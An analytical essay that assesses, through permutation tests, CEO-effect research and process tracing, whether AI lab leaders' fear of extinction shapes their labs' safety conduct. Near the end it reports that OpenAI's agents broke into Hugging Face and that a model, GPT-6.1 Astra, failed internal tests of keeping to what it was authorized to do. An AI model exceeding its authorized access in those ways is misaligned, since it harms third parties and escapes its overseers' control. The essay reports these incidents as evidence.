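A permutation test calculates what share of all possible orderings of the labs would fit a claim at least as well as the real one. If the ranks 1 to 9 were assigned at random, the three labs whose leaders signed could receive 84 different sets of ranks, and only one of those sets is 1, 2 and 3. The chance of getting that set is 1 in 84, or about 1.2 percent. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time, and this result is well below that threshold.

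Now suppose that "concerned" means having publicly warned of extinction, whether or not the leader signed that statement. Musk qualifies, and xAI came seventh. The four concerned labs have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 7, which add up to 13. There are 126 possible hands of four cards, and seven of them add up to 13 or less:

1-2-3-4, 1-2-3-5, 1-2-3-6, 1-2-4-5, 1-2-3-7, 1-2-4-6, 1-3-4-5

The chance is 7 in 126, or about 0.056, which just misses the usual cut-off. The labs' conduct was the same in both calculations, and only the researcher's judgment of Musk changed.

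Zhang is another borderline case. He signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute reports that he has acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. Adding him gives five concerned labs, ranked 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the chance is again 7 in 126. But this counts the leaders of DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as unconcerned, though their views are unknown. Leaving out those two companies raises the chance to 4 in 21, or 0.19.

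The result also depends on whether the researcher adds up ranks or scores. With scores, the result with Musk included is 4 in 126, or 0.032, which is significant again, because the top three labs are so far ahead that any group of four without all of them has a lower total.

So a researcher who wanted a particular answer could probably get it. Choosing the coding and the test in advance would normally prevent that, but anyone who follows AI already knows roughly which labs score highest. Signatures are easier to check than warnings, but a measure that classes Musk as unconcerned is a poor measure of belief, so the results that count him as concerned deserve more weight.

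At least five of the index's seven reviewers (Stuart Russell, Yi Zeng, Sharon Li, David Krueger and Robert Trager) signed the same statement. That makes a mild bias toward the signatories' labs a little more plausible.

### The same test within one country

Chinese regulation explains much of the Chinese companies' ratings, so it makes sense to repeat the test with only the five American-owned labs. Their order is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

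| Who counts as concerned | Labs compared | Ranks of concerned labs | Orderings at least as favorable | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who signed in 2023 | All nine | 1, 2, 3 | 1 of 84 | 0.012 |
| Leaders who warned of extinction | All nine | 1, 2, 3, 7 | 7 of 126 | 0.056 |
| Leaders who signed in 2023 | Five American-owned | 1, 2, 3 | 1 of 10 | 0.10 |
| Leaders who warned of extinction | Five American-owned | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |

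With five labs, neither coding in the last two rows could have reached 0.05 under any ordering, so those rows are not evidence that belief doesn't matter. The signatories' labs already have the best ranks available, and the chance is still 0.10. If Musk's lab had come fourth instead of fifth, the figure would have been 0.20.

The American comparison shows how much the 0.012 depends on mixing legal systems. All three signatories run American-owned labs, and American-owned labs hold the top four places. Part of the apparent correlation between worry and safety is therefore a correlation between nationality and safety, which could reflect law, money or the graders' familiarity with American companies. It is right to hold national law constant, but doing so leaves very little evidence.

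Other explanations of the labs' safety scores do better on the same test than a chief executive's fear of extinction. The four labs at the front of the race hold the top four places, which would happen by chance 1 time in 126 (0.008). The five companies that answered the institute's survey hold the top five, which is equally unlikely.

A low p-value in a permutation test is evidence against chance, but it doesn't help us choose between belief, position in the race and openness as explanations, because all three predict much the same ranking. Among the four leading labs, only Meta's leader did not sign, and Meta ranked fourth, which would happen by chance one time in four.

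A test is needed even though these nine companies are almost the whole industry, which leaves no wider population to make inferences about. If the aim were only to describe the nine, no test would be necessary. But the claim that belief causes conduct is about what the same labs would have done under other leaders, and leaders' beliefs could match their labs' conduct by chance even across all the labs in the world.

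### What poor measurement costs

The permutation tests treat each leader as simply concerned or not. A finer scale would make better use of the evidence, but both belief and conduct are hard to measure, and random errors in either one weaken the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of belief × reliability of conduct)

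Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences rather than error. Suppose the true correlation is 0.6, which is strong, and the reliabilities are 0.5 for belief and 0.6 for conduct. The observed correlation would be 0.6 × √0.30, or about 0.33, but with nine labs a correlation has to be about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

With measures that poor, even a perfect relationship between belief and conduct would produce a measured correlation of only about 0.55. A study of nine labs would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting the true correlation of 0.6. Statisticians usually want this chance, called the study's power, to be at least 80 percent, which would take about 70 labs. If the measures were perfect, about 20 would be enough.

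A correlation across nine labs is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.67, twice what these measures should show on average. Correcting 0.67 for measurement error, by dividing it by √0.30, gives a true correlation of 1.22, which is impossible because correlations can't exceed 1. Small studies with noisy measures tend either to find no significant correlation or to overestimate it.

Nobody knows the real reliabilities. The rank correlation of 0.9 between the institute's and SaferAI's scores doesn't establish them, because both groups relied on much the same company documents. Spearman's formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If leaders' warnings count toward both measures, the observed correlation could be higher than the true one.

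### Four editions of the index are not 36 cases

The institute has published four editions of its index, and pooling them would give 36 observations of the nine companies. If those observations were independent, a correlation of about 0.33 would be just large enough to be significant.

There are fewer than 36 grades because Mistral first appeared in July 2026. More importantly, a second grade for the same company mostly repeats the first. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators from its December 2025 edition, and the panel had one new member. For the eight companies in both editions, the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.96. Leaders' beliefs also rarely change much in seven months.

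A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that repeated measurements are worth:

companies × editions ÷ (1 + (editions − 1) × correlation between editions)

For nine companies and four editions, the effective sample size is 36 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.96), or about 9.3. The three editions after the first add the equivalent of about 0.3 of a company. Similarly, weighing nine people four times each would give more accurate weights, but the sample would still be nine people.

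The earlier editions are still useful for following one lab through a change in its leadership or its rules, but they don't increase the number of leaders being compared beyond nine.

### Labs that share people and promises

The nine companies may amount to fewer than nine independent cases. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. Francis Galton, in the audience, pointed out that neighboring societies might have copied their customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor, in which case Tylor had counted the same case several times.

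Some AI labs are connected through their founders. Anthropic and xAI both have founders from OpenAI, and Mensch worked at Google DeepMind before he co-founded Mistral. When people change companies, they bring their worries and their ways of testing models with them. Anthropic and OpenAI may have similar worries and similar tests because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

A crude way to allow for this is to merge related labs and repeat the test. If Anthropic and OpenAI count as one case, there are eight cases, and the two concerned ones rank first and second. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 28, or 0.036, up from 0.012 with all nine companies counted separately. If all three signatories' labs count as one case, the probability is 1 in 7, or 0.14. The right figure presumably lies between 0.012, which assumes the labs are fully independent, and 0.14, but there is no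 good way to say where.

The labs also influence each other. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta share threat information through their trade body, the Frontier Model Forum. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing development within days of each other. According to the Future of Life Institute, such offers depended on several companies stopping together, and no company committed to going first.

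A permutation test treats the labs as interchangeable cases with separate histories. If a lab's policy makes its caution depend on its rivals' caution, the labs' histories aren't separate, and the test understates the uncertainty.

### What thousands of chief executives can tell us

Management researchers have studied far more cases and still disagree about how much chief executives matter. They usually study return on assets, a company's profit as a percentage of the value of what it owns. They first remove the variation associated with the year, the industry and the company. The "CEO effect" is the share of the total variation that is then associated with the chief executive, and estimates of it are most often near 15 percent.

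Markus Fitza, then at Texas A&M University, argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* (2014) that much of the apparent CEO effect could be luck. He first measured an effect of 17.7 percent in 19,746 yearly results from 1,425 American companies. He then replaced the profits with random numbers, and the method still produced an average effect of 13.3 percent over 100 trials. He concluded that the CEO effect clearly distinguishable from chance was only 3.9 to 5.0 percent.

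Random variation in a company's results can look like the effect of its leader because most chief executives are in charge for only a few years. If a hundred people each roll a die six times, some will average much higher than others, and a naive observer could mistake their luck for skill.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the exercise with 20,348 yearly results from 1,399 companies and 3,627 chief executives. They left out chief executives who had served only one year. They got similar results with Fitza's method but thought he had misread them.

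| Analysis | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin, using Fitza's method | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The same, adjusted for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Their objection is easy to check. On average, each variable in a statistical model explains about 1/n of the variation by chance, where n is the number of observations. Their data had 20,348 observations and 2,228 more chief executives than companies, so chance alone should explain about 2,228 ÷ 20,348, or 10.9 percent, of the variation. This is almost exactly the effect they found in random numbers. The standard adjustment for the number of variables removes this chance effect. So does a multilevel model, which is designed for data that group chief executives within companies and companies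 within industries.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method researchers use. His original random numbers were independent from one year to the next, but real luck can last. A company that happens to own the right patent may do well for as long as one chief executive is in office, and the statistics will attribute that success to the chief executive.

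Quigley and Graffin seem right that the 2014 analysis overstated the role of chance, but lasting luck is harder to rule out. FORRT's *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a 2022 study with a much larger sample also found a high CEO effect. A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but it can't separate leadership from luck that lasts for a leader's whole tenure.

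Both sides of the dispute excluded companies that had only one chief executive during the whole period, because the chief executive's effect could not be separated from the company's. The same rule would exclude nearly every lab in the safety index, since Amodei, Altman, Hassabis, Zuckerberg and Musk have all been in charge since its first edition.

Quigley and Graffin also found that the CEO effect rose from 18.0 to 52.8 percent when they attributed variation to chief executives before companies, instead of after. Either the leader or the company could explain the extra 35 points or so. If a lab has only ever had one leader, either the leader or the company could explain all of the variation between that lab and others.

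Safety conduct could depend on leaders more than profit does, because a chief executive can order another month of testing, while profit also depends on whether customers buy. But the CEO effect covers everything about a person, including talent and contacts, and belief about catastrophic risk is only one part of that.

Other top managers also have important effects on firm performance, though smaller ones than the chief executive's, according to *The relative importance of CEOs and non-CEOs over firm performance* (Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle, 2019), which studied 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other top managers. Research that Quigley (2021) cites finds that the CEO effect varies by country, so an American estimate may be a poor guide to Z.ai or DeepSeek.

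### Where more cases could come from

Adding smaller developers is the most obvious way to enlarge the sample. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies, seven of which are not in the institute's index, so the two lists together cover 16. With 16 cases, the correlation needed for significance falls from 0.67 to about 0.50, which is still well above the 0.33 in the example.

The scores for the 16 companies aren't all comparable because the two groups scored different things, so somebody would have to grade every company again on one scale. Most of the additional companies don't build frontier models, so capability would become a bigger confounder. Leaders of smaller companies are also likely to have made fewer statements about extinction.

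Small developers also change quickly. The Center for AI Safety lists two more chief executives of AI developers among the 2023 signatories, Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Mostaque would be an especially useful case, because his company had published the weights of its image models, which few leaders worried about AI risk do. But both men left their companies within a year of the statement, so there is little later conduct under their leadership to compare with their signatures.

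Individual model releases would provide many more cases, since the big labs release several models a year, but they have the same weakness as repeated editions of the index. Suppose nine labs each release ten models, and the care taken over any two releases from the same lab is correlated at 0.5. By the formula above, the 90 releases count as about 16 independent cases. The figure could never exceed 18, however many models the labs released, because there would still be only nine leaders.

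Releases are much better for studying causes that change from one launch to the next. A researcher could check whether labs test for less time when a rival has just released something, or whether they published reports sooner once California required them. Good estimates of those effects would make it easier to judge how much is left for belief to explain, though they would provide little direct evidence about belief.

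Other hazardous industries have enough companies for the large sample that AI lacks. Airlines, chemical manufacturers and nuclear operators have decades of inspection reports and accident records, and many of them have replaced their chief executives several times. A study of 500 such companies could reliably detect a correlation as small as about 0.13. It could also use inspectors' findings to measure conduct, which depend less on what companies choose to publish.

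Results from other industries might not carry over to AI. Stelling and colleagues note that older hazardous industries learned gradually from accidents, which may not be possible if the first serious AI accident is irreversible. An airline's chief executive worries about crashes that have happened before, under regulators who can ground his planes. AI leaders may also have views on whether AI should replace humanity, a question with no equivalent in aviation. Evidence that worried executives run safer airlines would make it more plausible that Amodei's fears affect Anthropic, but how much more depends on how similar one thinks the two kinds of worry are.

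## Using changes and single decisions inside a lab

Researchers can learn more without adding companies by comparing each lab with its own past. Anthropic had the same founders, home country and legal form in 2026 as in 2023, so none of these can explain why it acted differently in the two years. Researchers can also examine a single decision, such as cancelling a launch, and work out who wanted it and why.

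### What a comparison over time removes

A lab's safety conduct in any year is roughly a sum of four parts:

conduct = fixed traits + b × leader's belief + industry-wide influences + the lab's own circumstances

Here b is the effect of belief, which is what we want to know. Subtracting the lab's conduct in one year from its conduct in a later year cancels the fixed traits:

change in conduct = b × change in belief + industry-wide changes + changes in the lab's own circumstances

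Labs that kept the same leader can show how large the industry-wide changes were. Suppose a lab's score rises from 50 to 62 after a worried leader replaces an unworried one. Over the same period, scores at labs that kept their leaders rise by 8 points because of a new law. The new leader might explain the remaining 4 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

This method still doesn't control for changes in the lab's circumstances. A new leader often arrives with new money, a new strategy or a crisis, and we can't use another lab to find out what effect those would have had without the new leader. The method also requires beliefs to change. If a leader has been equally worried for ten years, we can't learn from the lab's history how that worry affects its conduct.

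### Managers who change companies

Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed slightly over 500 top executives from one large American company to another, using data on about 600 companies from 1969 to 1999. Each executive had spent at least three years at two of the companies. They first measured how far each company's borrowing, investment and other choices differed from what its history and circumstances would predict. Then they checked whether an executive's second company differed from its prediction in the same way as his first.

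Executives often made similar choices at their second company. If an executive's first company carried one extra percentage point of debt, his second tended to carry about half a point extra. Adding the executives' identities to the statistical models raised the share of variation the models explained by more than four percentage points on average, and by about 11 points for the number of acquisitions.

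The second company might have changed its policies before the executive arrived. To check, Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each executive had joined three years early. In those three years, the second company's policies were almost unrelated to his record at the first, so the changes came after he arrived. But a board that has already decided to buy other companies may wait until its new chief executive arrives before it starts. Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge this, and they don't claim to have estimated a causal effect, because companies don't choose executives at random.

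*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) tested how much this matters. Company policies did not change by abnormally large amounts after departures unrelated to the company's performance or plans, such as deaths, but they did after other departures, such as dismissals. An earlier version of the study covered 8,615 companies from 1990 to 2007. The researchers' summary of that version, posted by Small (2011) as *Managers Who Lack Style*, reported no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after chief executives died, fell ill or, in some of the analysis, retired naturally.

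A before-and-after comparison around a planned change of leader can mislead, because the company may have chosen the leader to carry out a change it already wanted. The leader can still matter. Fee and colleagues found larger changes where boards probably had more candidates to choose from, which suggests that boards choose leaders for their style and that those leaders then manage that way. But they found no sign that managers carry a style from one employer to the next, which contradicts Bertrand and Schoar.

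Very few AI leaders can be studied in this way. Mustafa Suleyman ran Inflection AI and then, from 2024, Microsoft's consumer AI business. If his beliefs shape conduct, similar precautions should have appeared at both companies after he arrived. But he is only one case, and Microsoft is so much larger than Inflection that a difference between them would be hard to interpret.

### Deaths and hospital stays

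A chief executive's death in office is useful to researchers because the board did not choose when it happened. In *Good and Bad CEOs*, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2023) studied 449 deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012, of which 152 were sudden. In the four days around a sudden death, the company's share price fell by about 1 percent on average, which is not statistically significant.

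Price reactions varied widely around the average. The share price fell by at least 13 percent in a tenth of cases and rose by at least 11 percent in another tenth. The effects were especially large for founders. On average, prices fell by about 6 percent after the youngest founders died and rose by 7 percent after the oldest died. Investors seem to have judged well. Over the next three years, companies in the third with the worst price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable companies, while those in the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often.

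This helps to explain why Fee and colleagues found so little. They studied 109 deaths and combined sudden deaths with those that followed an illness, whereas Jenter and colleagues found an unusually wide spread in later performance only after sudden deaths. Researchers studying AI labs should therefore predict the direction of a change before measuring it. If one lab replaces a worried leader with a calm one and another does the opposite, each lab's conduct could change a great deal while the average across the two stays the same.

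Jones and Olken applied the same idea to countries in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005). They identified 57 national leaders between 1945 and 2000 who died of natural causes or in accidents, leaving out assassinations because economic trouble might have provoked them. They calculated how much economic growth changed from the five years before each death to the five years after, then ranked that change among the changes in the same country in other years. If leaders didn't matter, every rank would be equally likely, so an excess of very high and very low ranks would be evidence that they do.

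Growth changed sharply after leaders' deaths more often than chance would predict. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The deaths of autocrats affected growth, most strongly where no political parties or legislature limited the leader's power, but the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect.

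Even when a leader dies, the effect of losing his influence is mixed with the disruption of replacing him. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) avoids this problem by studying leaders' hospital stays, using records from 12,753 Danish companies from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day stay by the leader reduced operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8 percent of its average level. A stay by another senior manager had about half that effect.

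Failing companies might make their leaders ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only illnesses that medical research doesn't link to stress. Leaders might also put off treatment until a quiet month, so the researchers repeated it with only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would wait. The results held both times.

Bennedsen and colleagues found large effects in family firms and in companies without boards, which fits what Jones and Olken found for autocrats. If the same pattern applies to AI, a change of leader should matter most at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls the votes, and at xAI, which Musk controls. It should matter less at Anthropic, where some decisions need the approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But all these studies measure the effect of the whole person, including energy and skill. A chief executive's beliefs don't change when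 he goes into hospital, so his absence can show how much the company depends on him without isolating the effect of his worry.

### Executives with daughters

The most relevant comparison for a study of beliefs comes from Cronqvist and Yu (2017), in *Shaped by Their Daughters*. They reasoned that raising a daughter might make an executive care more about other people, and that having one is mostly a matter of chance. They compared the social responsibility ratings of large American companies, using data from 1992 to 2012 on 416 chief executives and their 1,084 children. The ratings cover areas such as diversity, the environment and the treatment of employees.

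Companies whose chief executives had a daughter scored about 9.1 percent higher than the median company, which is about a quarter of the difference associated with having a woman as chief executive. Cronqvist and Yu found a daughter effect of similar size when they looked at changes of chief executive within the same company. The objection that turnover is planned is weaker here, since boards are unlikely to choose people for having daughters.

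Parents who keep having children until they get a girl could distort the comparison, so Cronqvist and Yu also looked at first-born children. But they could not find family information for every executive, and a company can raise its responsibility rating by publicizing what it already does. Their estimate of the extra spending on responsibility, 10.4 percent of the median company's net income, also seems too large to accept without further evidence. A similar finding, that members of Congress with daughters vote more liberally on women's issues, largely did not hold in later congresses.

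If the result is right, something that changes a leader's values can change how his company treats other people. To repeat the study for AI, a researcher would need an event that happens more or less by chance, makes some leaders more afraid of catastrophe, and affects their labs in no other way. A frightening result from the lab's own model fails the last condition because it also frightens the staff and the lawyers.

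### The leadership changes that AI labs offer

None of the nine companies in the safety index has had a change that separates a leader's influence from other causes as well as a sudden death would. The table lists the most useful changes since 2023.

| Change | Likely cause | Did the final say move? | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2023: Hassabis takes charge of a merged Google DeepMind | The race to answer ChatGPT | Partly; Pichai stayed above him | Two research groups became one, with more pressure to ship products |
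| OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses Altman and he returns | The directors' distrust of Altman | For five days | Most of the directors left |
| OpenAI, May 2024: Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike leave | Leike blamed the company's priorities | No | OpenAI dissolved the safety team they had led |
| Meta, June 2025: Alexandr Wang arrives to head AI | Zuckerberg's unhappiness with Meta's progress | No | A new superintelligence lab, a hiring spree and a large stake in Scale AI |
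| xAI, February 2026: SpaceX takes over the company and several co-founders leave | Musk's reorganization of his businesses | No | New parent company and finances |

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 is weak evidence about whether a leader's beliefs affect safety conduct. Emmett Shear, who had publicly favored slowing AI development, was chief executive for only about three days, which he spent trying to resolve the crisis. That is too short a time to change how a company tests its models. The change to the board lasted longer, but Altman ran the company before and after it, so a comparison of OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 is better evidence of the effect of losing skeptical directors than of the effect of a leader's beliefs. Even the effect of losing those directors is hard to isolate, because the company was also growing very quickly.

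The departures of 2024 changed who worked at OpenAI, but they were also a response to how it was being run. Leike said when he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". If he was right, OpenAI's conduct had changed before the worried people left, so their absence can't have caused that part of the change.

Meta's change in 2025 is a better case in one respect, because Wang stayed long enough for his influence to show. His views also differ from those of Yann LeCun, who dismissed extinction fears and left the company later that year. Three months before joining Meta, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which treats advanced AI as a serious danger to national security. He must also approve each deployment. But Zuckerberg chose him while changing the company's strategy, which is the kind of turnover Fee and colleagues warn about. If Meta became more careful,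 Wang may have caused it, or Zuckerberg may have already decided to take the technology more seriously and hired Wang for that reason.

The changes at xAI in 2026 provide even less evidence, since Musk had the final say before and after them. Tony Wu, one of the two co-founders who had signed the statement on extinction risk, did leave as part of those changes. The other, Igor Babuschkin, had left in August 2025. Anyone who blames these departures for a decline in xAI's safety conduct also has to rule out the effects of the takeover.

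### Meta and xAI under the same leaders

Researchers can also look for labs whose conduct changed while the leader stayed. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the safety index, Meta rose from a D to a D+ and xAI fell from a D to an F, while Zuckerberg and Musk remained in control throughout.

| Domain | Meta, December | Meta, July | xAI, December | xAI, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
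| Risk Assessment | D | D+ | D | D- |
| Current Harms | D+ | D- | F | F |
| Safety Frameworks | D+ | C- | D+ | D |
| Existential Safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D | D+ | D | F |
| Information Sharing | D- | D+ | C | D |

The Future of Life Institute added two indicators between the two editions, on major safety incidents and on military use, but they didn't produce this pattern. Both belong to the Current Harms domain, and without that domain Meta's average letter grade still rises, from 0.80 to 1.12, and xAI's still falls, from 1.06 to 0.54. The new indicators may have hidden part of Meta's improvement.

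The panel also changed between editions. Eight reviewers graded the December edition, according to the Future of Life Institute. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman did not take part in July, when Robert Trager joined. Meta went from 0.07 points behind xAI to 0.67 points ahead. Suppose that everyone graded every domain and the six who stayed gave the same grades both times. If the two who left had each put xAI a full point ahead of Meta, Trager would have had to put Meta 3.25 points ahead of xAI to produce that change, which is about the distance from an F to a B+. Some reviewers skipped some domains, so one person could have had more influence than this calculation assumes, but a change of panel is unlikely to explain the whole reversal.

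Some of it may still reflect disclosure, since Meta began answering the institute's survey and xAI stopped. The reviewers may also have become stricter. In December they criticized xAI for not saying what it would do if a model crossed one of its danger thresholds. They made nearly the same criticism in July, but gave its framework a lower grade.

Other changes look more substantial. In December the institute urged Meta to take extreme risks more seriously and be more cautious about releasing model weights. By July, Meta was offering rewards to people who found flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

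If at least some of the change in conduct was real, a leader's fear does not by itself determine how careful his lab is. Musk is the clearer example, because he was still warning in 2026 that AI could kill everyone, yet xAI's grades fell in four of the six domains. Something else must have changed, such as the company's finances, its staff or how much attention he gave it. Zuckerberg's case is weaker evidence, because he may have become more worried after making superintelligence Meta's goal. Neither case shows that belief has no effect, since xAI might have scored worse in both editions without Musk's fear.

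Scores can also change when the leader doesn't. As far as is publicly known, all eight companies in both editions kept the same chief executive, and their scores changed by between −0.55 and +0.22. If a lab's score rose by 0.3 after a new leader took over, a researcher should hesitate to credit him, because a score has moved further without a change of leader. Under Jones and Olken's ranking method, even a larger change at that lab than at all eight others would have a one in nine chance of happening by luck.

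### Testing explanations of a single decision

Process tracing is a way to find out why something happened by comparing rival explanations with detailed evidence. Political scientists use it for events such as wars and revolutions that are too rare for statistics. For a decision at an AI lab, the rival explanations might be the leader's beliefs and outside pressure.

Some evidence is stronger than other evidence. A *straw in the wind* slightly favors one explanation, as when a leader mentions safety in an interview after canceling a launch. A *hoop test* checks for something that must be true if the explanation is right. For example, if the leader hadn't seen the alarming test results before the decision, fear of them can't have caused it. Passing a hoop test proves little, though, because a leader who acted for other reasons would probably have seen the results too.

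A *smoking gun* is evidence that strongly supports an explanation, such as an email in which the leader cancels a launch against the advice of his lawyers and sales staff. Its absence weakens the explanation only a little, because many sincere leaders never write such an email. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, failing this test does not eliminate an explanation. A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and rules out the other, but such evidence is rare.

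As an article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) notes, these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, which is a way of revising probabilities as evidence arrives. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if belief decided ÷ probability of the evidence if pressure decided)

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that belief, rather than pressure, decided the matter. She then finds evidence that had a probability of 0.6 if belief decided it and 0.2 if pressure did. Her new odds are 3 to 1 (1 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2), so the probability that belief decided it rises from 50 to 75 percent. A skeptic who started at odds of 1 to 4 would reach only 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

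The next table applies the rule to all four tests, starting from even odds. The probabilities are invented.

| Test | Probability if belief decided | Probability if pressure decided | Odds for belief if the evidence turns up | Odds if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 to 1 | 1 to 1.4 |
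| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 1 to 19 |

The probabilities in this calculation are guesses, so a researcher who wants a particular answer can choose numbers that produce it. Researchers can guard against this by writing down their probabilities before looking for the evidence and asking a critic for a second set. Two newspaper stories that rely on the same company statement should count as one piece of evidence.

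Belief and pressure may both have contributed to a decision. In a 2019 addendum to his article on process tracing, Collier (2011) credits later work with showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. For example, competition may affect a decision by changing the leader's beliefs. The odds above therefore apply only once the researcher has defined two explanations that can't both be true, such as "he would have done the same without the pressure" and "he would not have done the same without it".

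### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract in a dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February 2026, and the day before, Amodei publicly refused to give up those limits. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

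If Amodei's convictions decided the matter, we would expect him to have stated the two limits before the dispute, defended them in private as well as in public, and kept them after losing the money. If outside pressure decided it, we would expect Anthropic to have given in to whoever could hurt it most, probably the Pentagon. Pressure could still explain the refusal if Anthropic was more afraid of losing staff or customers who objected to military work than it was of the Pentagon.

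That seems possible but less likely, so 0.6 and 0.2 are reasonable guesses for the probability of a refusal under the two explanations, and the odds favor conviction by about 3 to 1. But the conviction may have been quite specific, since Amodei seems to have objected to machines choosing whom to kill. According to the Future of Life Institute, reporters later asked him whether Anthropic's AI had played a part in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he didn't know how the military had used it, but said the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision.

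The drafts exchanged during the negotiations would show when the two limits first appeared and whether Amodei ever offered to soften them. Anthropic's internal forecasts would show whether executives expected the refusal to win more business than it lost, in which case it was hardly a sacrifice. If Amodei turned down a compromise that his lawyers and sales staff recommended, that would be close to conclusive evidence that his beliefs caused the refusal.

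### Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge

Two days before Amodei's refusal, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy containing its 2023 pledge to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. Within one week, the same leader loosened a promise that competition had made harder to keep and held out against the government. His fear of catastrophe presumably didn't change in two days, so its level alone can't explain both decisions.

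If belief drives conduct, the simplest prediction is that a frightened leader keeps such a pledge, so giving it up counts against belief as the cause here. But a frightened leader might also give it up because he has concluded that pausing alone would only help less careful rivals. He should then try to replace it with something that serves the same purpose, such as a joint pause. Anthropic did endorse the option of a joint slowdown within months, but the Future of Life Institute found that this and similar proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

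If pressure made Anthropic drop the pledge, it should have done so just as the pledge was about to become a burden. The timing fits, because that month Anthropic was training Mythos Preview, which turned out to be exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But Anthropic is nearly always training a new model, so this timing is only weak evidence that pressure was responsible.

The company's public explanation is even weaker evidence. Anthropic would probably have argued that pausing alone is dangerous whether it believed this or merely found it convenient. If the probability of its making the argument is 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, someone who started at even odds should move only to about 1.1 to 1 in favor of belief.

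Dated drafts of the new policy and staff forecasts of Mythos Preview's abilities would be far more useful. A 2024 memo by Amodei arguing against a unilateral pause would support the view that his beliefs came first. If drafting began only after staff predicted that the next model would trigger a pause, pressure would look like a more likely cause. Meeting minutes might also show that Amodei wanted to keep the pledge but others talked him out of it, in which case his fear was real but did not decide the outcome.

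### OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the news that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and the company was in another training pause when the news came out.

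Belief and pressure both predict the decision to shelve the model, as they did OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack. Customers don't want an agent that ignores its limits, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve it whatever Altman believes. If the probability of shelving the model was 0.6 under belief and 0.5 under pressure, the decision shifts even odds to only 1.2 to 1 in favor of belief.

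OpenAI's next actions could separate the explanations better than the decision itself. If Altman's beliefs are responsible, the company should also restrict its own staff's use of the model, where a failure would attract less attention. It should still require the same test results before release, even if a rival releases something better. If pressure is responsible, OpenAI should become more willing to release the model as public attention fades, whether or not the model's behavior has improved.

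The most valuable document would be the recommendation of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, because the company's leadership can reject its advice. If the group judged the model safe enough to release and Altman held it back anyway, his own caution would be the natural explanation, unless his lawyers had also told him to hold it. If the group recommended holding the model and Altman agreed, any chief executive who respected the process might have made the same decision. Messages from before the tests would help to settle that, especially if they show whether Altman had set a standard the model had to meet or only a launch date.
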